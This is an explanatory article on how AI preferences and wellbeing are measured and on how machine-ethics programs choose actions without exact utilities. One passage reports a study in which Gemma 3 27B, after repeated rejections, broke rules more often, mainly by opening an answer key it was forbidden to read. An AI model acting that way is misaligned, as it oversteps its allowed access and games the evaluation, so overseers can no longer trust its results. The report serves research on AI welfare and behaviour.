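The Center for AI Safety lists average scores for common kinds of conversation, which according to the guide are for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Positive personal reflection, such as a user sharing good news, scored +2.30, coding scored +0.70, and tedious tasks scored −0.33. Conversations with a user in crisis scored −1.34, and attempts to get around the model's safety training scored −1.63.

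The zero determines the signs of these categories but not their ranking. If the true zero were 0.4 lower, five of the ten negative categories would become positive, including tedious tasks. The zero also affects the Center's AI Wellbeing Index, which ranks models by the share of conversations that are not clearly negative for them. Grok 4.2 ranked highest among the leading models and Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest, and larger models scored below smaller ones from the same company. A mistake about one model's zero could change its place in the index even if its choices stayed the same.

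Since choices between pairs can't fix the zero, locating it depends largely on whether models behave differently on either side of it. The researchers gave models a tool for ending the conversation, which turns the "would you end it?" question into a behavioural test. Models used the tool significantly more often in very negative conversations, and the difference was greater for larger models. This is good evidence that low scores go with ending a conversation. It is weaker evidence of where the neutral point is, because models might use the tool gradually more as scores fall, with no distinct change at zero. They may also have learned in training to withdraw from abusive conversations.

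The researchers also tested whether their measures are connected by adjusting the pixels of an image, step by step, until a model strongly preferred it to other options. The images look like noise to people, but models ranked them above 97% to 100% of a set of text descriptions that included a cure for cancer. The training used only the model's choices, yet the model's ratings of its own wellbeing rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and its writing became more positive. Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, reports that these images also made a model less likely to end a conversation. The researchers conclude that the measures share a common factor. This supports using them together, but a common factor can rise or fall without having a neutral point.

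### Objections to the model results

A model's answers can depend on how researchers ask. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found strong correlations between what some models said they preferred and what they did, but the models' answers to a wellbeing questionnaire were generally inconsistent across rewordings of the prompts. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested eight models on 18 dilemmas in two languages. Changing the language moved the models' choice rates by about 0.20 on average, although the study's main comparison, between two Anthropic models, came out the same way in both languages. Such shifts are a particular problem for measuring a neutral point, because it is an absolute level rather than a comparison.

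Mazeika and colleagues controlled for one effect of wording, a preference for the first option, by asking about each pair in both orders. But this can also hide the preference, because a model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time and appear indifferent between them.

A deeper objection is that developers can train both the behaviour and the signs of wellbeing. In *AI Welfare Is Bullshit*, Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that has no concern for truth. As *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) presents their argument, the same training process produces both a model and its welfare indicators, and nothing outside the indicators shows whether they are right. If so, several measures might agree only because the same training shaped them all.

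Ren accepts that training may explain some of the results. But he told Gioino that models also show patterns that, as far as he knows, no lab trains for, such as preferring a smaller amount of money now to a larger amount later. The philosopher Jeff Sebo told Gioino that the system might be expressing its own feelings, or it might be playing a character and representing what a helpful assistant would feel. If it is playing a character, the zero point may belong to the character rather than to the system.

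Jhaveri and colleagues answer Xiao and colleagues differently. They say functional welfare only has to help explain behaviour, so researchers can test it without first proving that a feeling lies behind it. They propose checking whether several indicators move together, whether they predict behaviour in new settings, and whether training changes more than the model's tone.

Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly rejected the answers of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. On ordinary requests, another model rated the frustration in Gemma's replies at 4.58 out of 10 after four rejections, compared with 0.33 in similar conversations without rejection. In other scenarios, Gemma broke rules more often after seven rejections, mainly by opening an answer key it was not allowed to read. All the indicators moved towards distress, but they peaked in different situations. After a neutral turn at the end of the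 conversation, the rated frustration had almost gone, but Gemma's own reports of negative feelings were still raised, so whether it was back to normal depended on the indicator. Jhaveri and colleagues think they are measuring a family of related states, which might not share a single neutral point.

A model's stated choices may also not guide what it does elsewhere. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment when answering direct questions than when playing strategic games.

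*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they had chosen. The researchers told each model that a good essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation would bring about an outcome from the top or bottom third of its preferences. No model reliably wrote better for the outcomes it preferred, even when the outcome was saving 1,000 lives. One commenter on *Do LLMs have desires*, a post about the experiment, asked whether the models were already doing their best. The reply was that simply telling them to try harder improved their work. Another commenter suspected that the models could tell the scenario was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes, such as funding research on bioweapons, did change the writing when they appeared in the same prompts.

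This result doesn't contradict the finding that models end bad conversations, because choosing to stop is different from making an effort. But the experiment also included prompts with no outcome, so good and bad outcomes can each be compared with none. If the fitted utilities had a zero that mattered for effort, the models should have written better for good outcomes than for none, and worse for bad ones. They did write worse for harmful outcomes, which training had probably taught them to avoid, but they wrote no better for good ones.

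## What do grades, ties and gaps in a ranking mean?

The language models in the last section had to pick one of two outcomes. People can usually also answer that neither is better, which can mean several things. A doctor might say this about two pills because they contain the same drug and so have equal value. The doctor might also say it when one treatment is better but speeds recovery by only an hour, which no patient would notice. The doctor might be sorting treatments into "effective" and "ineffective", and both are effective. Or the doctor might be unable to rank a treatment that offers a longer life with more pain against one that offers a shorter life with less.

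If the doctor only ticks "neither is better", we can't tell which of these cases it is, and that matters when we combine several answers. If two options are equal in value, anything better than one is also better than the other, and anything equal to one is equal to the other, so a program can give both the same number. In the other cases, these inferences can fail, so giving both the same number can be a mistake.

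### Differences too small to notice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee. The first, C₀, has no sugar, and each later cup has one more grain than the last, up to C₉₉₉. Someone who likes unsweetened coffee can't taste the difference one grain makes, so they are indifferent between C₀ and C₁, between C₁ and C₂, and so on. If indifference were transitive, they would also be indifferent between C₀ and C₉₉₉, but they clearly prefer C₀.

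The psychologist R. Duncan Luce used an earlier version of this example. As Suzuki (2010) quotes it in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, it had 401 cups, running from one cube of sugar to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, kept the idea that every cup has a utility but gave up the idea that people notice every difference in utility. The smallest change that someone can detect is a "just noticeable difference". In the simplest version, this is a fixed amount δ:

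A ≻ B if and only if u(A) − u(B) > δ

Suppose each grain lowers the utility of a cup by 1, and δ is 50. The drinker is then indifferent between C₀ and C₅₀, and between C₅₀ and C₁₀₀, but prefers C₀ to C₁₀₀, so indifference isn't transitive even across three cups. "Indifferent" here means only that the drinker has no preference between two cups, which may still differ in utility.

Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes worked out which preferences fit this formula. When the number of options is finite, a person's preferences fit it exactly when they meet three conditions, which together define a "semiorder":

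- Nobody prefers an option to itself.
- If A ≻ B and C ≻ D, then A ≻ D or C ≻ B.
- If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then for any other option D, A ≻ D or D ≻ C.

The last condition holds because A must be more than two thresholds above C, and no option can be within one threshold of both.

When two options differ by less than the threshold, comparing them directly doesn't reveal the difference, but comparing each with a third option sometimes does. The drinker can't tell C₀ from C₁. But they prefer C₀ to C₅₁, which has 51 more grains than C₀, and don't prefer C₁ to C₅₁, which has only 50 more than C₁. So C₀ must be slightly better than C₁, because two cups of equal value would compare the same way with every other cup. Real drinkers don't switch so sharply at the 51st grain, and psychologists have usually treated the threshold as statistical. Similarly, in the Thurstonian model from the last section,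 a small gap in utility means that one option is chosen slightly more than half the time.

A single fixed threshold doesn't suit every judge. Suppose a doctor scores three established treatments at 2, 5 and 8, and thinks a new drug could be anywhere from 0 to 10. The doctor ranks the established treatments but can't place the new drug above or below any of them. No fixed threshold fits this, because the best established treatment is more than two thresholds above the worst, and the new drug would have to be within one threshold of both. Instead, we can give each option an interval, with a lowest and a highest value:

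A ≻ B if and only if u_min(A) > u_max(B)

The doctor prefers one treatment to another only if its whole interval lies above the other's. Preferences that fit this formula are called an interval order. They must meet the first two conditions for a semiorder but need not meet the third.

Treating an unnoticeable difference as no difference can do harm. In an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, a man has a device in his body with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one, which makes his pain negligibly worse and earns him $10,000. He can never turn it down. Each step seems worth taking, but after enough steps he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. If he compares each setting only with the one before, he never sees a reason to stop, so he has to compare it with much lower settings too.

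### Grades that leave out a difference

Many moral theories assume that a person who comes closer to an ideal deserves a better evaluation. Takashi Izumo has argued for a view he calls coarse ethics, in which two people may deserve the same evaluation even if one of them is clearly closer. On this view, a teacher can be right to give two students the same grade while knowing which of them scored higher.

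*Information Loss under Coarse-Grained Partitions* (Izumo, 2025) formalizes this using a finite, ordered scale, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 100. A partition cuts the scale into "grains", which are unbroken runs of scores that don't overlap and together cover the whole scale. Each grain gets a label, such as "fail" or "pass". A scale with n scores has n − 1 places to cut it, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible partitions. A coarse grade doesn't have to be vague, since "excellent" might mean exactly 90 to 100.

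To measure what a partition loses, imagine that a teacher has lost the list of scores and remembers only the pass mark and how many students passed. With nothing else to go on, Izumo assumes that the students in each grain are spread evenly over its scores. The information loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

Loss = Σ P(s) × ln(P(s) / Q(s))

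P(s) is the share of students who really got score s, and Q(s) is the share in the teacher's reconstruction.

Suppose three students score 59, 60 and 100, and the pass mark is 60. The failing grain contains 60 scores and a third of the students, so each failing score gets 1/3 ÷ 60 = 1/180. The passing grain contains 41 scores and two thirds of the students, so each passing score gets 2/3 ÷ 41 = 2/123. The loss is 1/3 × ln 60 + 2/3 × ln 20.5, about 3.38. A different pass mark gives a different loss.

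| Pass mark | Who passes | Information loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 59 | All three students | 2.64 |
| 60 | The students with 60 and 100 | 3.38 |
| 61 | The student with 100 | 3.51 |
| 100 | The student with 100 | 2.61 |

A pass mark of 100 loses the least, partly because a pass then reveals the exact score. Izumo finds a similar result in a class of ten students with scores from 0 to 10. The average is 4.1, but a pass mark of 7, which only one student reaches, gives the lowest loss. He accepts that a teacher might find this odd, though it would make sense if the aim were to pick students for an honours class.

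A more serious limitation is that the measure doesn't reflect how differently people with the same grade performed. It depends on how many scores and students are in each grain, and on how the students bunch together, but not on how far apart their scores are. With a pass mark of 60, the loss is still 3.38 if the top student scored 61 instead of 100. Izumo proves that the loss is zero exactly when the students in each grain are spread evenly over its scores. So if 101 students each got a different score from 0 to 100, a pass/fail grade would lose nothing by this measure, although nobody could work out any student's score from it. The loss is zero because the measure is of how well we can reconstruct the overall spread of scores.

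### When a coarse verdict is better

According to Izumo, whether a coarse verdict is legitimate depends on what its audience can understand and what they need it for. A coarse verdict can be preferable because people can't act on a finer one. For example, a driver can't slow down to exactly 87.325 km/h, but can slow down to about 85. A warning that "your driving is dangerous" may also be more useful than a display that keeps recalculating the ideal speed, as long as the warning doesn't leave out an urgent risk.

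Another reason is that the extra detail doesn't matter for the question at hand. In one of Izumo's examples, a teacher gives two students' essays 30 points each, a failing grade. One student submits the same essay to an AI teacher, which gives it 30.1 and the other student's essay 29.8. It would be unreasonable to demand a new grade over this difference, since both essays are still well below the passing standard.

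Coarse ethics also requires a grader's simplified verdicts to cover enough of the original cases. They may turn a difference into a tie but must never reverse it. This rule is easier to break than it seems. Suppose a self-driving car scores two actions on five duties and adds up the scores.

| Action | Exact scores | Total | Rounded scores | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the driver in control | −1.01, 0.61, 0.64, 0.67, −1.38 | −0.47 | −1, 1, 1, 1, −1 | 1 |
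| Take control | 1.18, −0.66, −0.49, −0.85, 1.27 | 0.45 | 1, −1, 0, −1, 1 | 0 |

Rounding the scores changes the preferred action from taking control to leaving the driver in control. It doesn't reverse the order of the two actions on any single duty, but the small errors add up across duties. Rounding only the totals would not have reversed the order.

The pass mark of 60 never reverses the order of the three students, but it still looks unfair. The one-point gap between 59 and 60 decides who passes, while the forty-point gap between 60 and 100 makes no difference. The essay example avoids this problem because both scores are far below the pass mark. If the AI teacher had given the essays 59.8 and 60.1, the same 0.3 points would have decided who passed. The student who failed could then use Izumo's reasoning to argue that such a small difference shouldn't matter.

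Moving the pass mark helps only if the scores have a gap to put it in. With three students, a teacher could choose 80. With thousands, someone will probably be just below any pass mark. Likewise, if we label some of the coffee cups "sweet" and the rest "not sweet", two neighbouring cups somewhere in the row will have different labels even though nobody can tell them apart. Having the same grade is transitive and being indistinguishable is not, so grades can't always match what a judge can notice.

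Izumo suggests that an AI teacher could warn a human teacher when a grading rule loses too much information. But his measure wouldn't detect the near miss, because the loss would still be 3.38 if the failing student had scored 0 instead of 59. His argument works better for reporting a verdict than for acting on it. A school can tell parents "pass" or "fail" and still check the exact scores and how reliable they are before it turns down a student with 59.

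### Options with no ranking

Sometimes no finer score exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides incomplete preferences by whether a person could complete them, and in how many ways. Someone who hasn't thought about a question may find only one answer once they do. In other cases, they could fill the gap in several ways, and nothing settles which. Or they may be unable to fill it because they can't weigh the options' advantages against each other. For example, someone may be unable to say whether it would be worse to lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda.

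The small-improvement argument tries to show that two options can fail to be equally good even when neither is better than the other. *Values Compared* (Rabinowicz, 2009) explains it with an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was a better artist than the other. Now imagine Mozart+, who is slightly better than Mozart because he lived a little longer and wrote another Requiem and a few more operas. If Mozart and Michelangelo were equally good, Mozart+ would also have to be better than Michelangelo. But the extra works don't seem to make him better than Michelangelo, so Mozart and Michelangelo weren't equally good.

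Chang concludes that two things can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal. To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, she starts with a sculptor who is much worse than both. She then imagines a long series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last in only one respect, ending with Michelangelo. The bad sculptor is comparable with Mozart, and it seems that no such small improvement could change that, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart.

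Rabinowicz finds this unconvincing because it is too much like the row of coffee cups. A series of steps that each seem harmless can lead from a clear case to a clear case of the opposite, with vague cases in between. Vagueness also threatens the small-improvement argument. Perhaps one of the artists is better, or they are equal, but it is indeterminate which. Or perhaps there is an answer and we don't know it. Chang argues against both explanations. Rabinowicz leaves the dispute open and only tries to show that parity is possible.

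A threshold could explain the example too. If Mozart has a utility of 0, Michelangelo 5 and Mozart+ 11, and a judge notices only differences of more than 10, then the judge will prefer Mozart+ to Mozart and have no other preferences. To rule out a threshold, we need an example that improves both options. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, uses a trip to Australia and a trip to South Africa, each with or without an extra $100. Each trip is better with the $100, but adding it to one trip doesn't make that trip better than the other. This pattern breaks the second condition for a semiorder, which requires at least one of the trips with the $100 to be better than the other trip without it.

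Interval orders have to meet the same condition, so intervals don't work here either. This is a problem for the philosopher Joshua Gert, who used them to explain parity. On his account, A is better than B if rationality requires preferring A, and they are on a par if preferring either one is permissible. He gave each option an interval of permissible strengths of preference, and counted A as better only if its whole interval was higher. But if the permissible strengths for the Australian trip run from 10 to 30, an extra $100 should only raise them to something like 11 to 31. The intervals overlap, so the trip with $100 doesn't count as better. Intervals also can't represent the rule that anyone who badly wants the trip should want the trip with $100 even more.

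Rabinowicz keeps Gert's idea of permissible preferences but applies it to whole rankings. For the four trips, these three rankings might be permissible, each from best to worst:

- Australia with $100, Australia, South Africa with $100, South Africa.
- South Africa with $100, South Africa, Australia with $100, Australia.
- The two trips with $100, tied, and then the two trips without it, tied.

Each trip is below its improved version in all three rankings, but no other pair of options keeps the same order in all three. The permissible rankings determine how any two options are related.

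| Relation | What the permissible rankings have in common |
| --- | --- |
| A is better than B | All of them put A above B |
| A and B are equally good | All of them tie A with B |
| A and B are on a par | At least one puts A above B, and at least one puts B above A |
| A and B are incomparable | All of them leave A and B unranked |

A permissible ranking can have gaps. Rabinowicz treats a preference as a disposition to make a reasoned choice. An indifferent person has this disposition and picks either option without trouble. A person with a gap sees reasons on both sides but can't balance them, and if forced to choose, does so without resolving the conflict. In any one ranking, A can therefore be above B, below B, tied with B or unranked against B. The set of permissible rankings can contain any non-empty combination of these four relations, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations between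 two options.

Some of the 15 may never occur. Rabinowicz isn't sure that two things of the same kind are ever incomparable in this strict sense. The best candidates are tragic dilemmas, such as a mother's choice of which of her children to save, where both preference and indifference seem wrong. But those attitudes may be morally wrong without being irrational. He also admits a weakness in the model. It makes "better" transitive only because every permissible ranking is transitive, and many philosophers think the transitivity of "better" is more certain than any rule about what people may prefer.

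### When a program records a gap as a tie

Many programs give each option a single number, so they cannot mark two options as unranked. If unranked trips are recorded as tied instead, Australia equals South Africa, and South Africa equals Australia with an extra $100. All three then get the same number, which erases the only comparison everybody was sure of, that the Australian trip is better with the extra $100.

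A program that stores a separate result for each pair can rank the Australian trip with $100 above the same trip without it and still lose the money. Suppose it has the trip with $100 and accepts any swap between tied options. It swaps this for South Africa, then swaps South Africa for Australia without the $100, and ends up $100 worse off. Unlike the stamp collector in the money pump, it loses money without having cyclic preferences. If it also recorded every unnoticeable difference as a tie, it could swap its way along the row of coffee cups from C₀ to C₉₉₉.

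It is therefore worth finding out why a judge said "neither is better".

| Reason | How to check | What to store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal value | Any clear improvement to one option puts it ahead | The same number for both |
| Difference too small to notice | The options compare differently with some other option | Different numbers and a threshold |
| Same grade | A finer score separates them | The grade, and the score if there is one |
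| No ranking | A clear improvement to either option doesn't put it ahead | A gap, or several permissible rankings |

These checks require asking people extra questions, since a "tie" label alone doesn't contain the answers. Developers who train language models on ties and graded preferences face the same problem, because people may use the same label for different reasons.

A program can store a gap by keeping several utility functions that all respect the known preferences, and counting A as better than B only if every function gives A the higher number. A higher number from one function isn't enough to show that an option is better, because a single function always puts one option higher or makes them equal, even where the ranking has a gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can usually recover the original incomplete ranking from the set of all functions that respect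 the known preferences.

The program then needs a rule for choosing. An option is "optimal" if it is at least as good as every alternative. If the choices are Australia with $100, Australia without it, and South Africa, none is optimal, because none is at least as good as both of the others. An option is "maximal" if no alternative is better, so South Africa and Australia with $100 are both maximal. Every finite set of options has at least one maximal option. A program that recorded the gaps as ties would accept all three trips.

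Rabinowicz considers a stricter rule, on which an option is worth choosing only if nothing ranks above it in at least one permissible ranking. Suppose there are two permissible rankings of three trips, one with Australia first, Japan second and South Africa last, and the other in reverse order. Neither of the other trips is better than Japan in both rankings, so Japan is maximal. But in each ranking another trip is above Japan, so it fails the stricter rule.

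Even the stricter rule doesn't prevent the two bad swaps, because each swap is a choice between only two trips, and either is acceptable. Rabinowicz notes that a person with gaps in their preferences can make the same mistake if they don't think ahead. A program can avoid it by keeping a record of the trips it has given up. Before the second swap, it would compare Australia with both South Africa and the trip it started with, Australia with $100.

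## How have machine-ethics programs chosen actions without exact utilities?

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 49 papers describing 48 machines with some ethical theory in their programming. Some designers have avoided exact utilities by having programs learn rules from ethicists' verdicts. Others have classed each consequence only as good or bad, or have ranked values by priority.

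### Learning rules from verdicts

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a program that works out a general rule from ethicists' verdicts on pairs of actions. The program describes each action only by how far it satisfies or violates certain duties. Each duty gets a positive integer if the action satisfies it, a negative integer if the action violates it, and 0 if it does neither.

In GenEth's main example, a car's software can take control or leave the driver in control. The example starts with three duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. In the first case, an object is ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver in control scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicists prefer leaving the driver in control, so GenEth subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's and stores the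 result, (0, 0, 2). It also stores the reverse, (0, 0, −2), as a verdict the rule must not give.

A rule consists of clauses, and each clause sets a minimum difference for every duty:

a is preferable to b if and only if, in at least one clause, Δdᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every duty i

Here Δdᵢ is a's score on duty i minus b's score, and vᵢ is the clause's minimum for that duty. GenEth starts with the lowest possible minimums, (−2, −2, −2), which every pair of actions meets. It then raises them until the clause rejects (0, 0, −2) but still accepts (0, 0, 2). The result is (−2, −2, −1), so one action is preferable to another if it scores at most 1 lower on the driver's autonomy.

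In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead. The ethicists want the car to take control, which gives (0, 2, −2), but under the existing clause the opposite action is preferable. GenEth raises that clause's minimums to (−2, −1, −1) and adds a second clause with minimums of (−2, 1, −2). An action is now preferable if it is at most 1 worse on each of lane-keeping and autonomy, or if it is at least 1 better on lane-keeping. This method, inductive logic programming, searches for logical rules that fit every positive example and no negative one.

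Sometimes two cases have the same numbers but opposite verdicts. If the ethicist stands by both verdicts, the numbers must leave out some difference between the cases, so the ethicist has to add a duty or allow a wider range of grades. For example, the car's grades for preventing collisions first ran from −1 to 1, but a case with a bale of hay in the road needed −2 to 2.

### A care robot's choice

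*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) works through a decision by an eldercare robot. It is time for the patient's medicine, the patient has refused it after the robot's reminder, and the robot's battery is full. A decision tree, which the developers derived from their ethicist's examples, turns these facts into grades for six actions. The table omits two of the robot's seven duties, which concern a patient who is unresponsive or has not moved for a long time, because every action gets 0 on them here.

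| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Avoid harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warn the patient that it will notify an overseer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Go back to waiting for a task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge the battery | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind the patient again | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

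The robot's rule has ten clauses. Warning and notifying differ only on autonomy, where warning is 1 better, so warning ranks higher. Warning is harder to compare with waiting, because it is 2 better at avoiding harm and 1 better at staying ready, but 2 worse at doing good and 1 worse for autonomy. One clause covers this case. It requires an action to be at least 1 better at avoiding harm, at most 2 worse at doing good, at most 1 worse at honouring commitments, and no worse at preventing immobility. It sets no limit for the other duties. Warning meets these conditions, and no clause ranks waiting above warning.

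Comparing the remaining pairs puts the six actions in the order shown in the table, so the robot warns the patient. Its developers can explain the choice by citing the clause that decided it and the ethicists' verdicts behind that clause.

### Are the grades ordinal?

Liao and the Andersons say that 1 means "some" and 2 means "much", but these grades are not purely ordinal, because renumbering them without changing their order can change whether the robot prefers one action to another. Suppose we call some good 2 and much good 3. Waiting then scores 2 for doing good and warning still scores −1, so warning is 3 worse. The clause allows a loss of only 2, and none of the other nine clauses ranks the pair, so the robot has no basis for preferring warning.

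GenEth could learn new minimums to fit the new numbers, so this alone doesn't show that the original numbers were special. But subtracting grades loses information under either numbering, because the rule treats all pairs with the same difference alike. With grades from −2 to 2, going from a serious violation (−2) to no violation (0) is a difference of 2, and so is going from no satisfaction (0) to much satisfaction (2). An ethicist who thinks the first change matters more has to change the grades or add a duty before GenEth can represent that view.

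Some minimums depend only on order. With whole numbers, "at least 1 better" means "better", and "at least 0 better" means "no worse". A limit such as "at most 2 worse" also depends on the number of steps between values.

The rule needs much less than a utility function, though, because it never adds one duty to another. We could double every autonomy grade and every autonomy minimum, while leaving the other duties alone, without changing a verdict. We could also add 10 to every autonomy grade, since that cancels out when we subtract. Each duty therefore has its own interval scale, with no defined way to compare a step on one scale with a step on another. In the previous section, rounding errors added up across duties and reversed the self-driving car's choice. That can't happen here, although rounding a grade can still push a difference past a minimum.

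The clauses still trade duties off against each other. These trade-offs come from verdicts on particular cases and can have limits that fixed weights don't allow. If a gain of 1 on avoiding harm makes up for a loss of 2 on doing good, fixed weights imply that a gain of 2 makes up for a loss of 4. The robot's clause allows a loss of at most 2, however large the gain. Anderson and Anderson say they had already proved that linear weights can't capture how the duties interact.

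A rule with several clauses can also contradict itself. GenEth learned its rule for the car from six cases. One clause makes an action preferable if it is at least 1 better than the alternative at staying in lane, and another does the same for preventing harm to people. Suppose the car can stay in its lane and hit someone, or leave the lane and miss them. Each action is then preferable to the other. Liao and colleagues take this to mean that neither action is preferable, which would leave the car free to hit the person. Anderson and Anderson admit that six cases don't cover everything a car needs, and an ethicist who noticed this conflict could add it as a seventh. Until then, the program can't distinguish a conflict between clauses from two equally good actions.

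### The "Ethical Turing Test"

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's rules against the answers of five ethicists. They wrote 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists answered all of them, and 123 of their 140 answers, or 88%, matched the program's. A majority of the ethicists agreed with the program on every question.

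One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%, and the lowest individual score was 75%. GenEth had learned from the cases used in 60% of the questions, and its rules reproduce the training verdicts on those cases by design. On those questions, the test measures whether other ethicists agree with the verdicts used to train the program. Only about 11 questions tested whether the rules extend to new cases. Each dilemma had two actions, so guessing would match about half the answers.

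Most disagreement came from the questions about whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who refuses treatment. Anderson and Anderson think machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that not acting is also a moral choice, and that keeping machines out of such decisions gives up whatever good the machines could do.

### Using only good and bad

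A coarser approach drops the grades and classifies each consequence only as good or bad, which assumes that we already have a neutral point. It draws on the principle of double effect from Catholic theology. Roughly, a person may cause something bad as a side effect of doing good, but not as a means to that good.

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, turn this into a check that a robot can run. The robot needs a model of which events cause which, what the agent intends, and the utility of each event. An action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

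1. The action itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The utilities of the action's direct consequences add up to more than zero.

HERA tests whether one event is a means to another by removing the first from the model and checking whether the second still happens. In one example, a care robot wants Mr Smith to exercise, so it tells him that it will end up in the junkyard if he doesn't. He believes the lie, exercises and becomes healthy. The false belief has a utility of −1 and his health has a utility of 5, so the total is 4 and the lie meets the fifth condition. But without the false belief he would not have exercised, so a bad consequence is a means to a good one, and the fourth condition forbids the lie.

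The first four conditions use only the signs of the utilities, so the lie would still be wrong if Mr Smith's health were worth 5,000. The fifth condition, proportionality, also depends on their sizes. When someone diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and it kills one person on another track, HERA gives the death −1 and the rescue 5, for a total of 4. If we give the death −6 instead, every sign and the ranking of the two consequences stay the same, but the total is −1 and diverting the trolley becomes impermissible. Only multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number is sure to preserve the sign of every such total, so proportionality requires a ratio scale that covers every kind of good and harm.

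The amounts in the trolley example come from counting deaths. There is no such count for a false belief or a man's health, so the −1 and the 5 are assumptions.

We could avoid exact utilities by asking people for an ordinal judgement of whether the whole package of consequences is better than nothing happening. But ten possible consequences can form 1,024 packages, and unless we assume that values add up, we can't work out the answer for one package from the answers for others.

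HERA also includes the Pareto principle, which uses only signs and permits every option that no other option dominates. One option dominates another if it keeps all of the other's good consequences, adds no bad ones, and has at least one extra good consequence or one fewer bad one. The principle gives a clear answer in Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel's boat example, where a boat will sink and drown all four people unless the crew throws the heaviest one overboard. He dies either way, so throwing him out saves three people and makes nothing worse.

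| Principle | Divert the trolley | Throw the man overboard | Lie to Mr Smith | Values it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Amounts on a common scale |
| Double effect | Permissible | Permissible | Forbidden | Signs, and amounts for the fifth condition |
| Pareto | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Signs |

HERA's version of double effect permits the crew to throw a man into the sea but forbids a robot to tell a lie that would make someone healthy. The man would have died anyway, so by HERA's test throwing him overboard doesn't cause his death. When a principle ignores the amounts of good and harm, its verdicts depend heavily on the causal model.

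The Pareto principle is also very permissive. It allows both diverting the trolley and doing nothing, because each option saves someone the other doesn't. In another example, a robot can either kill three people or bake a cake, and it isn't sure which of these is good. If deaths and cakes are both bad, the principle permits both actions, because each avoids something bad that the other causes. A robot that knows only whether each outcome is good or bad can't tell that three deaths are worse than an unwanted cake.

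The robot can learn those signs from people's reactions. It starts with a 50% belief that cakes are good and a 50% belief that deaths are bad, and it assumes that praise or blame is correct 80% of the time. After it sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, both beliefs rise to 80%. The sizes, 1 for the cake and 3 for the deaths, are fixed in the model from the start.

### The house that would not evacuate

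Ignoring amounts can make a rule too strict as well as too permissive. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that used a version of the same five conditions. During a fire at night, the home could turn on the lights and tell people to leave, and they needed the lights to find their way out. The developers gave "people are safe" a utility of 10 and "lights on" a utility of −1, because lights use electricity.

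The lights were therefore a bad means to a good end, so the home would not evacuate. An action has to meet both the fourth and fifth conditions, and of these only the fifth compares the 10 with the −1. The model looked simple, but its developers hadn't expected this result. Dennis and Fisher take it to show that asking people to approve a list of values isn't enough, because they may not see what the list implies. The two also want developers to check a program's choices in scenarios where the right answer is clear, such as a fire.

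Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. This use is then a side effect rather than a means, so the home can evacuate. The change affects only how the model divides up the events. Another solution is to class small costs as neutral, but a home that did this everywhere would have no reason to turn the lights off.

### Ranking the values

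Designers can also rank the values themselves. Under lexical priority, a program compares two actions on the most important value first and moves to the next value only if they tie, as a dictionary orders words by first letter and then by second. So no gain on a lower value can make up for a loss on a higher one.

Dennis and Fisher describe a robot that followed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. When a person walked towards something dangerous, the robot compared plans for stepping in at different places. Under the first law, the better plan was the one that kept the person further from danger. Obeying orders ranked second and protecting the robot ranked last. For each law, the program needed to know only which of two plans was better, or that they were equal. The developers checked every combination of these answers for two and three plans, and found that the robot chose a plan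 that broke the third law only if every other plan broke the first or second. This proves that the program follows the ranking, but doesn't establish whether the ranking is right.

Dennis and Fisher also worked on an uncrewed aircraft that had to make an emergency landing. Harming people was the worst violation, followed by harming animals, then damaging the aircraft, then damaging property. The aircraft would land on an empty road only if no empty field was available. Landing on the road and landing in a field with power lines both put property at risk, so the ranking alone gave no reason to choose one over the other, even if one was likely to cause far more damage.

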